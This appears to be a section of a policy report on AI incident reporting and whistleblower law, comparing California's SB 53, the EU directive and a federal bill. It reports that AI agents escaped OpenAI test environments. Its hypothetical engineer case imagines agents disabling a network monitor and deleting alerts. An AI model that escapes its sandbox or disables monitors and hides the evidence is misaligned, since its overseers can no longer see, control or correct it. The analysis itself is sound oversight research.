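The most direct evidence comes from US environmental law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examines which facilities voluntarily disclosed their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators may have targeted facilities that had more violations to disclose, which would explain part of the link between enforcement and disclosure. Still, the result supports combining a credible threat of inspection with leniency for companies that come forward.

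Individual companies have also corrected their records under pressure. Cruise amended four reports, and the device maker BD filed many overdue ones after an FDA inspection. Enforcement can therefore recover missing information from the company involved, but these cases do not show that it made other companies report more.

The Cruise case's effect on the rest of the self-driving industry would be hard to measure. Less than nine months after the consent order, NHTSA changed which crashes companies had to report, and companies were also putting more automated cars on the road. A researcher could use police records to find serious crashes that were reportable under both the old and new reporting rules, then compare the share that companies reported before and after the penalty.

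## Whistleblower protections and what insiders reveal

Employees can expose incidents that leave no trace outside the company. The FDA learned from seven of the manufacturer's employees how often the Ancure device had malfunctioned. At the end of July 2026, two people familiar with OpenAI's internal investigation told Reuters that it had uncovered earlier cases of agents escaping from their test environments. One said the agents had apparently stayed inside the company's network, so outside researchers could not have found those escapes in public records.

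The chance that an insider reveals an incident depends on how many people know about it. If 20 employees know, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If the company tells only three people, the chance falls to 6%. If better legal protection raises each person's chance from 2% to 5%, the chance with 20 employees rises to 64%. In practice, colleagues do not decide independently, and one dismissal could deter all 20 from reporting.

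### Whom SB 53 protects

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Since SB 53 made reporting a legal duty, this protection also covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a required report is missing and tells the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI counts this among SB 53's main achievements.

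SB 53 gives further rights to "covered employees", whom it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights is one kind of critical safety incident, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The text gives some support to the broader reading, because the employment provisions count a weight theft that causes only property damage as a critical safety incident, while the reporting duty requires death or injury.

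A covered employee may disclose either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, public statements or incident reports.

The employee can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. "Federal authority" is undefined, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress.

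To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. The protection holds even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

### The internal channel

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise these concerns anonymously and internally. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

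An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but weakly founded suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. Companies may often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous message, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. If only five people reviewed an incident, for example, a detailed account of that review would narrow the search to those five.

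### Burden of proof, remedies and the yearly summary

An employee who sues over retaliation first has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the developer's action. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This second step matters because the developer holds most of the records that explain why it fired someone.

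A court can order temporary relief before the case is decided, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. The prospect of a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the state's own fine, which is at most $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for a missing incident report.

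From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. Like Cal OES's summary of incident reports, it will contain only anonymous totals. If Cal OES counted three company reports and the Attorney General counted five employee reports, the public could not tell whether they concerned the same incidents. The Attorney General also need only summarize reports by covered employees, so the summary may omit reports that other employees made under the general law.

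### Contractors, lawful dangers and rewards

Contractors lost their protection shortly before SB 53 passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they are an employee, but an outside evaluator probably could not, even though evaluators may be the only outsiders who see an incident. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop evaluators from taking their concerns to a regulator.

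An employee outside the covered group has no protection for reporting a danger if the company has broken no law. Even a covered employee has to connect the danger to a catastrophic risk, which requires a high threshold of casualties or damage. Casualties from a new kind of software failure are very hard to estimate in advance, and an employee who is unsure may say nothing. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

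SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. A single SB 53 fine is at most $1 million, so it would not meet that threshold. Even if California paid an employee 30% of the maximum fine, the resulting $300,000 may be much less than the shares and future salary at stake.

### An engineer with an unreported incident

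Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in California learns that AI agents disabled a monitor on the company's network for two days and deleted the alerts. Nobody was hurt. The company's lawyers decided that the event did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the company filed no report. The engineer thinks the lawyers are wrong but isn't sure.

The engineer's legal position depends on what they reasonably believe.

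| Reasonable belief | Protection for any employee | Protection for a covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| The law required a report and the company did not file one | Yes | Yes |
| The company broke its published safety framework or misled the public about it | Yes | Yes |
| The company broke no law, but its activities pose a catastrophic danger | No | Yes |
| The company broke no law, and the danger is serious but not catastrophic | No | No |

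The engineer in the first row does not have to prove that the incident was reportable. But Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, and the company could cite that decision to argue that nobody could reasonably think a smaller incident met it.

The second row may be safer. If the company promised in its framework to investigate every disabled monitor and did not investigate this one, the engineer can report the broken promise without settling what counts as catastrophic risk. The framework is public, so the engineer can check its wording before deciding.

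Incident reports are confidential, so the engineer may not know whether the company filed one. A company that had filed could resolve the concern by showing staff the receipt. If the company had not filed one, the engineer could call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the lack of confidentiality requirements for reports to the authorities. According to the Assembly committee, however, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

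### The EU's whistleblower directive

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to reports of breaches of the Act. Before then, the directive protected an AI company's employee only if the report also concerned a field already within its scope, such as product safety or data protection.

The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed workers, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers.

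There are three ways to disclose a breach:

1. **Internally.** Organisations with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months after that to give feedback.
2. **To an authority.** The person can do this first, without telling the employer. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
3. **Publicly.** The directive protects this if an authority has received a report and failed to act in time. It also does so if the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to an authority would bring retaliation or be futile, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

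If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The employee does not first have to show that the report contributed to the decision, as they would in California.

If the engineer worked in Dublin, the disabled monitor would probably not be a "serious incident", because it caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition. The company would then break no rule by not reporting it. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure their models, so the engineer could report a suspected breach of those duties. The directive also covers conduct that is lawful but defeats the purpose of EU rules. The company might respond that the Act does not apply to internal testing, which is unresolved, as described earlier.

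The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. Insiders can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. People who report to an EU body qualify for the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where this protection may be of little use. A directive operates through each member state's own law, and an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would struggle to invoke Irish law against the employer. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the permitted recipients of disclosures. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Brussels if no American office has the expertise to understand them, but neither legal system may clearly protect those who do.

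### The federal whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would fill several gaps in California's law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. They could report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger.

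Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

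Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill may not cover evaluators hired to test frontier models or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The second gap matters especially for missing incident reports, because failing to report an incident to California breaks no federal law and so would not by itself be a violation under the bill. The San Francisco engineer would instead have to argue that the company had failed to respond properly to a danger.

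Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was still under negotiation late in the year, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Like other pending federal bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

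### How often insiders expose corporate fraud

In 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and regulators outside the financial markets each accounted for about 13%. No single group dominated, so an authority that relied only on insiders would have missed most of these cases.

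The count includes only frauds that came to light. In a later study, the same economists examined what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. From the extra frauds that emerged, they estimated that employees, journalists and auditors together normally detect only about a third of frauds.

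Rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In the 2010 study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available. Healthcare also differs from those industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

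A study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos provides better evidence of cause and effect, because it compared parts of the United States where court decisions had strengthened or weakened whistleblowers' financial incentives to file False Claims Act suits. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and a larger share of suits settled. If the extra suits had mostly been baseless, that share would probably have fallen.

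Whistleblowers whose names are known often suffer retaliation. In 82% of the cases with a named employee in the 2010 study, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their job significantly changed. That figure excludes anonymous whistleblowers, who may have fared better. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The rise may partly reflect changes in who answered or what they counted as retaliation.

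Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints to the federal workplace-safety regulator when their state raised unemployment benefits. Losing a job had become less costly, so more people were willing to risk being fired for complaining. Anti-retaliation laws may have a weaker effect, because an employee who wins in court might wait years for the money.

These studies all concern fraud or workplace safety, where the employee usually knows what the law forbids. An AI engineer often has to guess whether an event must be reported, and neither a reward nor a ban on retaliation would remove that doubt.

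### What insiders at AI companies have revealed

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter protesting that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects. It does not explicitly protect public warnings, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give.

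Insiders contributed to several disclosures in 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* reproduces the opening of Reuters' September story on the German wiki. The story drew on two people familiar with the matter and on outside research. Insiders also told Reuters that efforts to widen OpenAI's inquiry had met resistance inside the company, which OpenAI denied. Anonymous accounts like these are useful leads, but readers cannot judge how much each source saw or whether they had a grievance.

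Other employees said they had warned their leaders. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, citing Reuters, reports that five people familiar with the matter described security concerns that had reached OpenAI's executives and board. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and too little checking of software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI* (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff warnings. OpenAI rejected that claim and pointed to its internal reporting channels. If the employees are right, their leaders already knew of the concerns, and SB 53's requirement to inform directors would have changed little.

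OpenAI fired three members of its safety team around the beginning of October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that one, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and described a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the firings to METR or to the breach. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied wrongdoing and wrote that the company's statements about the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak."

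Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not help him, because METR is a private organisation and not a permitted recipient. He would have a stronger claim if he had raised a protected concern with a superior and could show that this contributed to the firing. The case also shows a weakness in voluntary outside investigations, since an employee who helps an evaluator find missing information may have less legal protection than one who calls the Attorney General.

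California sued OpenAI in November and blamed the Hugging Face attack on what Attorney General Rob Bonta called an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising concerns, though no court has tested that allegation.

It is not publicly known whether anyone has used SB 53's protections or the AI Office's channel to reveal that a company failed to report an incident. Reports through both are confidential, so the lack of public cases does not show that employees aren't using them. But some employees may doubt that reporting is worth the risk. In a survey of frontier AI employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.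 Because they chose to answer a whistleblower charity's survey, these respondents may be more worried or distrustful than their colleagues.

### False reports, trade secrets and personal risk

Some employees will misunderstand what they saw, and a few may invent an incident to hurt a manager. Reports can also overwhelm an authority. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. California and the AI Office should get far fewer because they have only a few frontier developers to supervise. Both can also check a claim before accusing anyone, for example by asking the company for the logs of a particular test. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, while protecting those who make reasonable mistakes.

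Companies also have real reasons to control information, including trade secrets. Mediafax recounts the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. But telling the Attorney General about an incident is very different from giving a competitor the model's code. SB 53 gives covered employees' reports the same confidentiality as companies' incident reports. A 2016 federal law also shields people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It helps an engineer who suspects the company failed to report an incident more than one who thinks the company is acting dangerously but legally.

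Ganz and Koch object that SB 53 asks too much of individual employees. Most of the reporting duty applies only after harm, so the state may depend on an employee risking their career to warn it earlier, a risk an inspector who found the same problem wouldn't face. Insiders also report only what they notice and consider serious, so their silence is weak evidence that a company's reports are complete.

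An insider's report is more useful to officials if they have the power to follow it up. An employee can tell them which logs to request, what the company calls an incident internally and who attended the meeting where managers decided not to report it. In California, the Attorney General can use such a lead to subpoena records, but would first have to ask Cal OES, which receives the companies' reports, whether the company had reported the incident.
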